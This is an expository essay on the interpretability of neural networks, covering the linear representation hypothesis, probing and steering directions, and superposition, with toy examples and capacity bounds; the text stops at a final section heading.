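Even a short program can be less readable than it looks. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 essay by John Wentworth, illustrates this with a standard causal model. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The words make the model seem easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. The same model could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If we replace the words with random strings, the model works as before, but we learn much less from reading it.

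Wentworth argues that interpretability is the task of connecting a model's internal symbols to things in the world, and that people who write logical or causal models skip this task by writing the labels themselves. A node labelled "tree" is no easier to check than a neuron that seems to respond to trees. He sees an advantage in neural networks because, without labels, people are less likely to assume they already know what the parts mean.

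A commenter agreed with much of this but thought the title went too far, because size also matters. A model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but if the models have a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, neither is easy to interpret. The commenter preferred to say that logical systems can also be giant, inscrutable messes.

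The letter-counting program supports both of them. Its variables have helpful names, `same_tok` and `hist`, but we could rename them `v1` and `v2` without changing what the program does. A reader could still work out their meaning in a minute or so, because the program has only two lines and starts from tokens, whose meaning is known. A language model also has known tokens at its input and output, but a reverse engineer has to work inwards from them through many layers, and at each layer has to identify the variables before working out what they mean.

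## Are concepts stored as directions?

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" in a recurrent language model gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". So if we start at "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", we end up near "queen". If the same difference separates many such pairs of words, the network in effect has a direction for gender.

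With this arithmetic, GloVe, a later set of word vectors, got 75 percent of analogies right on one test but fewer than 30 percent on a larger one (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). Researchers still extended the idea from words to everything else a network might represent. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues stated it as the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The number of new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" rose from two that year to 447 in 2025.

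The hypothesis has a strong version (all features are directions) and a weak version (some are). The strong version looks false, since some models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues prefer to test one feature at a time, specifying the model, layer and data.

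A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which feature it is trained to detect. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small GPT model that had learned the board game Othello. The probes reached 99 percent accuracy when distinguishing "my piece" from "your piece", but only 62 to 75 percent when distinguishing black pieces from white ones. The lower result alone could easily be mistaken for evidence against a linear code.

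### Difference, probe and steering vector

"Gender is a direction" can mean that the differences between "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and other such pairs all point the same way. It can also mean that a linear probe can predict gender from an activation. Or it can mean that adding a certain vector, called a steering vector, to an activation changes the output from "king" to "queen" without changing anything else. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out how these three senses are related at a transformer's last layer in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

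Write h for the last-layer activation and u(y) for the vector by which the model multiplies h to get the score of token y. The softmax then makes P(y) proportional to exp(h · u(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)).

The difference between the two token vectors is therefore a linear probe. If the differences for all male–female pairs are positive multiples of one vector b, then b is a gender probe for every pair, so the first sense implies the second. A trained gender probe may also respond to correlated concepts. For example, if French text were mostly about men, it might respond to French, but b would not.

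Steering gender requires a write direction a, which may differ from the read direction b. Adding a to h changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by a · (u(queen) − u(king)), so a · b must be positive to make "queen" more likely. To leave the output language unchanged, a must also be at right angles to the read direction for English versus French, and to that of every other concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. The write direction therefore depends on the read directions of all these concepts, while b depends only on gender words.

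### Why ordinary angles can mislead

Researchers often compare directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. But the training objective doesn't determine these angles, because the architecture leaves the coordinates of the residual stream arbitrary. At the last layer, we can multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the transpose of A⁻¹, which can change the angles but doesn't change any prediction.

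Here is a toy vocabulary of four words in two dimensions, before and after such a change, which adds each word's second coordinate to its first:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| king | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| queen | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| roi | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

To compensate, every activation (h₁, h₂) becomes (h₁, h₂ − h₁). The gender difference, queen minus king, is (2, 0) in both versions, but the language difference, roi minus king, changes from (0, 2) to (2, 2), so the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees. The smaller angle is not evidence that the model confuses gender with language.

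Park and colleagues therefore replace the dot product with a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are at right angles by definition. They estimate it as

⟨b, b′⟩ = bᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b′,

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. The estimate assumes that knowing one property of a randomly chosen word, such as being French, tells us little about a separable one, such as referring to a woman. Even then, the theory leaves as many numbers undetermined as there are dimensions, and Park and colleagues simply set them all to 1.

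In the second version of the toy vocabulary, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The causal inner product of (2, 0) and (2, 2) is 0, as it should be. The inverse also turns read directions into write directions, a = Cov(u)⁻¹ b. For gender, it turns the read direction (1, 0) into the write direction (1, −1), which is at right angles to the language difference. The three senses fit together because word pairs give the read direction and the causal inner product converts it into the write direction.

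### What the tests on LLaMA-2 found

Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, such as country and capital or verb and past tense. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences within word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the direction for gender did not.

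Steering the model with a direction computed from word pairs changed the most likely word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen", and with a moderate push "king" dropped out of the top five. For a sentence about who usually rules a monarchy, the top word became "woman" rather than "queen". The log-odds are a linear function of h, so a linear response is guaranteed at the last layer. The result is informative because the direction worked in new contexts and barely affected other choices, such as whether to capitalise the word.

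The evidence that separable concepts are orthogonal (at right angles) is weaker, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically around 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the orthogonality shows up almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues add that rescaling by the covariance can itself make random vectors nearly orthogonal. Chance doesn't explain the exceptions, though. Verb forms had substantial inner products with each other, as did pairs of languages, which we would expect of related concepts.

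The framework also has a narrow scope. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that it covers only binary concepts that can be expressed as a pair of single tokens, so it excludes truthfulness. The framework's theorems also apply only to the last layer, while most probing and steering is done in the middle layers.

### Why training might produce directions

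The softmax gives one reason to expect directions. Suppose that whenever the context changes, the odds of "queen" against "king" change by the same factor as the odds of "woman" against "man". If the two contexts have activations h and h′, then

(h′ − h) · [(u(queen) − u(king)) − (u(woman) − u(man))] = 0.

If contexts vary in every dimension, this can only hold when the part in square brackets is zero, so the two differences are the same vector. A regularity in the text therefore becomes a pair of parallel vectors in the model. The regularity is only approximate in real text, since "queen" can also mean a chess piece or a rock band. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a fuller theory, in which two things promote linear structure. One is the combination of softmax and the usual training loss, and the other is the training algorithm's tendency to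 find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

This explains the last layer, but researchers tend to find the clearest directions in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for traits such as refusal and sycophancy worked best at the 15th layer. They consider this mismatch between theory and experiment an open problem. One possible explanation is that later layers can easily use directions, because a single neuron can pick out a feature that lies along one. This is plausible, but Lee and colleagues regard this kind of explanation as largely speculative.

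Whether a model stores a relation linearly may also depend on how often the related things appear together in the training data. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to use a linear map to predict the vector for one thing from the vector for a related thing in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. This worked for relations whose members often appear together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast in a model that had learned both relations well, so a model can have learned a fact without storing it in this linear form. The link with frequency is only a correlation so far, and a linear map between two vectors is a looser structure than a single direction.

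### Writing along one direction and reading along another

At the last layer, the read and write directions for gender could differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows how much these directions can differ at any layer. It writes an activation as z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its write vector. A read vector bᵢ recovers zᵢ if bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ is close to 0 for every other feature j. The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ don't have to point the same way, and the write vectors of different features don't have to be at right angles.

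We can see this by exaggerating the change to the toy vocabulary. If we add ten times the second coordinate to the first, instead of adding it once, we get these vectors:

| Feature | Write vector | Read vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | (1, −10) | (1, 0) |
| Language | (0, 1) | (10, 1) |

A text with strength 1 for both features has the activation (1, −9). The gender reading is 1 and the language reading is 10 − 9 = 1, so both are exactly right. But each feature's write and read vectors are now 84 degrees apart, and the two read vectors are less than 6 degrees apart.

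Garg and colleagues prove that this can happen for many features at once, even with more features than dimensions. Their construction starts with nearly orthogonal vectors cᵢ, one for each feature, and two more directions, p and q, that are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ. The write vectors are cᵢ + s·p and the read vectors are cᵢ + s·q, where s is a number. The added terms hardly affect the readings because p and q barely overlap. With s = 3, the cosine similarity is only about 0.1 between a feature's write and read vectors, but about 0.9 between any two write vectors.

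These arrangements require long vectors. The cosine similarity of aᵢ and bᵢ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and accurate reading forces the dot product to be close to 1. If no vector is longer than L and the reading error is at most ε,

cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) ≥ (1 − ε) / L².

With L = 1 and a negligible error, the two directions must coincide, and different features must be at right angles. With L² = 10, as in the construction with s = 3, the bound allows a cosine of 0.1. Long read vectors also amplify noise. In the table, an error of 0.1 in the first coordinate changes the language reading by one unit.

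The proof shows what is possible, but not what trained networks do. The angle also depends on the coordinates, since the model in the table makes the same predictions as the original toy model, where each feature's read and write directions coincide. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains the general rule. If we multiply all activations by an invertible matrix M, steering vectors are also multiplied by M, but probes are multiplied by the transpose of M⁻¹. There is no natural way to convert one into the other without choosing an inner product. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one may not support another.

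### Reading and steering in trained models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the difference in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness, and positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. One natural direction for each concept is the mean difference Δ, the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. Another is Σ⁻¹Δ, which uses the within-class covariance Σ to give less weight to noisy directions.

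The two might suit different purposes. Suppose that the averages for true and false statements differ by (1, 1), and that statements of each kind have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The best probe is then proportional to (1, 0.11), because the second coordinate is too noisy to be of much use. Steering along the probe would barely change the second coordinate, even though the averages differ equally in both.

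Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two, proportional to (Σ + kI)⁻¹Δ, where I is the identity matrix and a larger k brings the direction closer to Δ. They compared the directions at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. In all three models and for both concepts, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

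*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests a reason. Ordinary probes partly rely on directions that have little effect on later layers. Probes restricted to directions with a large effect on later layers steered much better, especially in early and middle layers, and detected concepts almost as well as ordinary probes did.

The mean difference isn't always the better choice. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies what determines which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows. The direction between class averages separated the cases best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with an average of four probes, each trained on a different kind of conflict, scored 0.530. Both results are evidence against choosing a steering vector by how well it can be used to read a concept. They are still consistent with the concept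 being linear, since in each case it could be read using some direction and changed using some direction.

### When steering fails

Steering vectors often work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each vector was the mean difference in activations between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

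This would be evidence against the hypothesis for those behaviours, but the same pattern can appear when the hypothesis is true. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured the separation between classes as the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the classes. Across six models and 38 datasets, this measure had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked. They then made artificial activations in which every feature was a direction by construction. In these, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 with how close the mean difference came to the true direction. It was much more weakly related to the number of other active features, and unrelated to how much the features overlapped.

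So steering may fail because the examples gave a bad estimate of a direction that would have worked. The artificial data can't show that this happens in real models, because linearity is built into it. A useful test would be to collect cleaner examples of a behaviour that is hard to steer, which should improve steering if the problem is estimation. Braun's comparison of seven types of prompt complicates this explanation, because the prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. If each behaviour had only one effective direction, we would expect the vectors closest to it to work best.

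Other failures depend on where in the model researchers intervene. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer. The test was whether the correct token ranked first. Across 24 pairs of categories in five models, a concept's best accuracy under the logit lens predicted how well it could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering towards a continent in Llama 8B raised the probability of the target word by 77 percentage points. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the effect was typically below one point.

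In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens never found the right answer to factual questions and steering had no effect, although a small nonlinear network could recover the answer more than 70 percent of the time. Billa takes this as a sign that the information is present but nonlinear. But the logit lens tests only one linear map, as Billa acknowledges, and a concept could lie along a direction that later layers must transform before the output step can use it. The failure shows that the mean difference at that layer isn't aligned with the output. Showing that the representation is nonlinear would also require ruling out other linear maps.

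Steering a model towards one concept can also change related concepts. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions for 32 pairs of opposites, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft. The higher the cosine similarity between two directions, the more steering along one affected the other concept. These similarities closely matched how people in a survey associated the same qualities. The concepts therefore behave like directions, but they can't be controlled independently. The result also suggests that ordinary angles are informative in practice, even though the training objective doesn't determine them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features with many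 close neighbours are also harder to steer, but the correlation is weak (about −0.2 in one test).

Steering can also fail because of what the rest of the network does with the changed activation. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes unreliable steering to the model's loss curving sharply along some directions in activation space, in a way that varies between inputs. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that two inputs can need nearly the same change and still respond differently to the same steering vector. Both results can occur even if a concept is linear at one layer, because the layers after it are nonlinear. Sadeghi and Becker found similar variation when they steered models towards saying that they didn't know an answer. Steering made the models abstain 18 to 44 percentage points more often on wrong answers they gave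 inconsistently, but only 2 to 5 points more often on wrong answers they kept repeating.

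## How can a network store and compute with more features than it has dimensions?

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A language model probably needs many more features than that. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that models contain information about people who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. Superposition fits in more features by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely.

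### The toy model

The toy model has to copy its input through a bottleneck. The input x is a list of n feature values, and a matrix W compresses it into a vector h with only d dimensions. The transpose of W expands h again, and the network then adds a bias b and applies a ReLU:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ, which measures how much feature j contributes to the reading of feature i. To copy every feature perfectly, WᵀW would need 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which is impossible when n is larger than d.

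Elhage and colleagues generated the inputs themselves, so they knew what the features were. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Dropping a more important feature reduces the network's performance more. Sparser features are active together less often, so overlap between them causes errors less often.

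In one experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than five, at first by pairing features that pointed in opposite directions. The less important features overlapped first. A version without the final ReLU never stored more than five features, however sparse they were.

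*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the case of two features stored in one dimension, which shows what the ReLU contributes. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. With W = (1, −1), the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both values are exact unless both features are active, in which case h is 0 and the network outputs 0 for both. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Storing one feature exactly and always guessing the average p for the other gives an error of p(1 − p), so sharing the dimension is better when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01, sharing gives an error about 50 times smaller. Without the ReLU, a linear readout of h can account for at most half the variance of either feature.

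Elhage and colleagues varied feature importance and sparsity in a network of this size and found sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, storing both features in the one dimension, and giving the second feature the whole dimension.

### Five features in a plane

With five equally important, sparse features and two dimensions, the network arranges the directions as a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, activating feature 1 alone gives a reading of 1 for that feature, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for its two neighbours and −0.81 (the cosine of 144 degrees) for the other two. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings down to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative readings.

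The next table shows the readings before the bias, with the network's output in brackets.

| Feature | Angle | Only 1 active | 1 and 3 active | 1 and 2 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 (0.69) | 0.19 (0) | 1.31 (1) |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 (0) | 0.62 (0.31) | 1.31 (1) |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 (0) | 0.19 (0) | −0.5 (0) |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 (0) | −0.5 (0) | −1.62 (0) |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 (0) | −0.5 (0) | −0.5 (0) |

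When one feature is active, the only error is that the bias lowers its reading to 0.69. Trained networks compensate with longer vectors. If the vectors' squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, a feature at full strength gives a reading of exactly 1 and the others give 0, but a feature at half strength gives only 0.28.

When features 1 and 3 are active, their vectors add up to a shorter vector that points along feature 2, so the network outputs feature 2, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. The longer vectors don't help. If all five features are active at the same strength, their vectors cancel and h is zero, as it is for an empty input, so no decoder could distinguish these two inputs.

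This is why superposition needs sparse features. Elhage and colleagues obtained their pentagon with each feature active 5 percent of the time. At that rate, only 2.3 percent of inputs have two or more active features, compared with 81 percent if each feature were active half the time. When they made one of the five features more frequent, the others moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the pentagon changed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

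But two active neighbours, such as 1 and 2, cause no error. Each adds 0.31 to the other's reading, which cancels the bias, so both outputs are exactly 1. Accuracy therefore depends on which features occur together, as well as how many.

In a larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, many features formed small separate groups, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues report that a related model, with a quadratic objective in place of the ReLU setup, tends to form one large block of overlapping features.

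Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. In 2024 Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Some neurons still came to represent several features, because their random starting weights happened to favour more than one feature and training never separated those features.

### How many directions fit

A plane quickly becomes crowded, but spaces with many dimensions have far more room. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions exceeds ε in size with a probability of at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). Among n vectors there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than ε is less than n²·exp(−dε²/2). Whenever this is at most 1, a set of n vectors with no such pair must exist. So the argument guarantees at least

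n = exp(dε²/4)

nearly orthogonal directions. If we allow overlaps of up to 0.1, we get about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 784 million in 8,192, since doubling the dimensions squares the number.

The overlaps can't all be negligible, though. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the squared dot products between different vectors, counting each pair twice, add up to at least n(n − d)/d. For five vectors in a plane, this minimum is 7.5, which the pentagon achieves.

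The number of directions that fit in a space also doesn't determine how many features can be read at once, because interference between active features adds up. If 20 features are active and each overlaps a given read direction by 0.1, the error can reach 2, twice the size of the signal. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, deals with this problem. If at most k of n features are active, roughly k·log(n/k) dimensions are enough to recover all their values exactly. The decoder finds the feature values that would produce the observed vector and have the smallest sum of absolute values. This works for suitable sets of directions, and random sets are suitable with high probability.

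### How many features the next layer can read

The compressed-sensing decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum and applies a simple function. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how many dimensions a layer needs if a fixed linear map must read every feature to within an error ε, for every possible set of k active features. They proved that about k²·log n dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k)·log(n/k) are necessary, ignoring constants that depend on ε. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the compressed-sensing requirement but roughly quadruples the linear one.

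The upper bound is easier to see. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, k active features can't disturb any reading by more than ε. The number of dimensions needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted overlap, so it grows as k².

The lower bound must hold for all possible read and write directions, which may differ. Garg and colleagues put the dot product of every read vector with every write vector into a matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 for features to be read correctly, and its rank is at most d. By a known theorem, such a matrix must have some large off-diagonal entries if d is small. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large subset of the features, so many pairs must interfere, and at least one feature must receive interference from 2k others. At least k of these push its reading the same way, so if they are active together, the total error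 exceeds ε.

Superposition is still possible under this result, since the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if k stays fixed. But the limit on simultaneous features is much stricter than in compressed sensing. Giving each reading its own bias and activation function doesn't help much. Garg and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for detecting whether binary features are present.

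The requirement that every combination be readable is a demanding one. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead for a high chance of success on a given input, with random directions that don't depend on which features are active. Interference then has random signs and mostly cancels. Without other noise, the number of dimensions needed for a failure rate of at most δ is

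d = (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ),

which grows with k rather than k². For a million features, 20 of them active, an error below 0.5 and a 1 percent failure rate, this gives about 3,060 dimensions. The random construction that protects against every combination needs about 88,000.

Vompa's condition seems closer to what training optimizes for, because failing only on unusual combinations of features adds very little to a network's loss. But real features aren't active at random, and some combinations that would be negligibly rare if they were may be common in text.

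### From dropping features to storing them all

These bounds describe what someone could design. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied what training does in a large toy model. They used 10,000 features of equal importance and frequency, with an average of 50 active at a time, and varied the number of dimensions.

In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though nothing distinguished them. The vectors in one group had similar lengths, and those in the other shrank almost to zero. As the network became wider, more features joined the first group, until it included all of them. The network stored more features than it had dimensions both before and after this point, so a network can use superposition and still drop most of its features.

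The split makes sense if we compare the costs. A dropped feature costs the same at any width, while a stored one suffers from interference, which falls as the width grows. Storing all the features in a narrow network would make every reading too noisy. The transition to storing everything comes at a width of about

E·log(n/E),

where E is the average number of active features. With natural logarithms this is 265 for the main experiment, times a constant that the theory gives only roughly. It has the same form as the compressed-sensing requirement. Beyond the transition, the loss is inversely proportional to the width and grows roughly with the square of E. When some features are much more frequent than others, the network needs more dimensions to store all of them, but its loss is lower.

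Large language models may show a similar relation between width and loss. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted from superposition that loss is proportional to 1/d, where d is the model's width, and found that it falls as d^−0.91 in open-weight language models. This fits the prediction fairly well, but it doesn't establish that interference causes the loss, since other mechanisms could produce similar exponents.

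### When overlap helps

The theory so far treats interference as noise, which is reasonable when features are independent. But in the pentagon, two active neighbours corrected each other's readings, and this can happen systematically when features are correlated. As an extreme case, suppose that two words always appear together and that the network has one dimension for them. If both have weight 0.71, the reading of the first word is

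0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂,

which is 1 when both are present and 0 when both are absent. Half of the reading comes from the other word, and the result is exactly right.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this with the toy model and real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, excluding words such as "the". Each input recorded which of these 10,000 words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. This kept the correlations of real language, and the true features were still known. In the trained networks, "December" contributed to the reading of "Christmas", and related words formed clusters instead of spreading out as far as possible. The names of the months lay in order around a circle.

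The clusters were clearest when the network had only 200 dimensions. They weakened at 800 but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalises large weights. In the two-word example, weight decay favours sharing a dimension because that takes a total squared weight of 1, while storing the words separately takes 2.

In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions reproduced the ring. Wider networks arranged the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference, and a network with 12 dimensions gave each feature its own dimension. So one network can have reasons to use both strategies, and the number of dimensions and the weight penalty help determine how much it uses each.

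The drawback of using correlations is that the network's readings partly reflect what usually occurs instead of what is there. In the two-word example, a text that contains only the first word produces a reading of 0.5 for both words. Vompa mentions "Christmas in July" as an unusual combination that a network could only represent by controlling the interference between features. Relying on correlations, in a sense, gives up some of the benefit of composition, which is that familiar parts can combine in new ways.

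Elhage and colleagues had already seen some effects of correlation in very small networks. The networks tended to put correlated features at right angles, placed them close together when there was no room, and finally merged them. Prieto and colleagues add that realistic correlations can produce the large-scale structure that researchers see in language models. But their network only reconstructs lists of words, so language models may have similar clusters for other reasons.

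### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and the number of neurons could limit computation more tightly than storage. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, which takes two neurons per feature because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute it for 100 features. Each neuron served one feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse, the network shared neurons between features and computed approximate absolute values for more than the 20 features that 40 neurons could handle without sharing.

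One trained network handled interference by making it lopsided. A neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), then adds half its output to the first answer and twice its output to the second. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the second answer correctly receives 1, and the first wrongly receives only ¼. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first answer correctly receives 1, but the second wrongly receives 4. Another neuron corrects this larger error by making the second answer negative, so the final ReLU sets it to zero.

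*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how far such sharing can go, using the task of computing the AND of every pair of features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron's output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. To check whether features A and B are both active, we average the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

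Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons and represents each feature with a random subset of them, including each neuron independently with probability 1/10. The subsets for two features then share about 100 neurons.

| Active features | What the 100 neurons do | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | All of them output 1 | 1 |
| A and C | About 10 also contain C and output 1 | 0.1 |
| C and D | About 1 also contains both C and D and outputs 1 | 0.01 |

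A threshold of 0.5 separates the first case from the others. The same 10,000 neurons also compute the AND of every other pair, which gives the layer about 50 times as many ANDs as neurons. But if A is active together with five features other than B, the reading is around 0.5, so the method depends on sparsity, just as storage does.

In the general result, each subset is a smaller fraction of the layer as the layer grows, which reduces the error. If each feature has its own input neuron, the number of neurons needed for n features grows only as the eighth power of log n, but this is still large in practice. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion, before any constants. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer first has to read them approximately, and the required width grows roughly with the square root of n.

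The bias also affects how many features a layer can tolerate while computing ANDs. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) calculates that a midpoint bias reduces this number to its fourth root, so a layer that could have tolerated a million features would tolerate only about 32. This result is for very wide layers, but it means that capacity depends on how a layer filters interference as well as on its size.

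### How noise builds up

A false reading of 0.1 is harmless after one layer, but the next layer computes with it. If every layer doubles the error, an initial error of 0.01 exceeds 0.5 after six layers. A layer may also be unable to compute with a feature even when a plane separates the cases where the feature is present from those where it is absent. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable in this way while no MLP layer can make their AND separable, because the gap between the cases may be arbitrarily small.

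The natural remedy is to round values back towards 0 and 1. For example, the function

r(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

turns everything below 0.25 into 0 and everything above 0.75 into 1. It takes two neurons per feature, which a network in superposition doesn't have. Hänni and colleagues therefore combine rounding with a random code that many features share, and put such a correction layer after each computing layer. By their argument, a network of width d can then carry out a deep circuit of logic gates with a width of about d^1.5, on all but a tiny fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the proof of this deeper result is only a sketch.

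There is weak evidence of error correction in a real model. In 2023 Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small barely affected its output, while larger changes had a noticeable effect. Hänni and colleagues interpret these plateaus in the output as possible signs of error correction.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, built a different network that rounds its results to exact values, so errors don't build up. It computes n′ chosen ANDs with about √n′·log n′ neurons if at most two input features are active. In the most common case, where each input feature affects few outputs, the network first sends each AND's inputs to a group of neurons assigned to that AND. The groups for different ANDs can overlap. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes this network's higher capacity, which grows almost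 as fast as the square of its width, to the thresholding after each stage.

Adler and Shavit also proved that no network can do much better. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of n′ ANDs, in any order, by changing only its weights. Every order needs different weights, and there are n′! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(n′!) bits. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million weights of 8 bits each. A square matrix with that many weights is about 1,520 wide. In a few layers, d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d such features, though they can store exponentially many.

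This limit applies to an architecture that must be able to learn any task of this type, and a particular task may need a far smaller network. Hänni and colleagues can therefore compute about n²/2 ANDs with roughly √n neurons without violating it. Their network always computes the AND of every pair, so its weights don't have to record which pairs were chosen. The ANDs that a language model needs are presumably neither arbitrary nor a complete set, so its true capacity could differ from both results.

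### Does training find these solutions?

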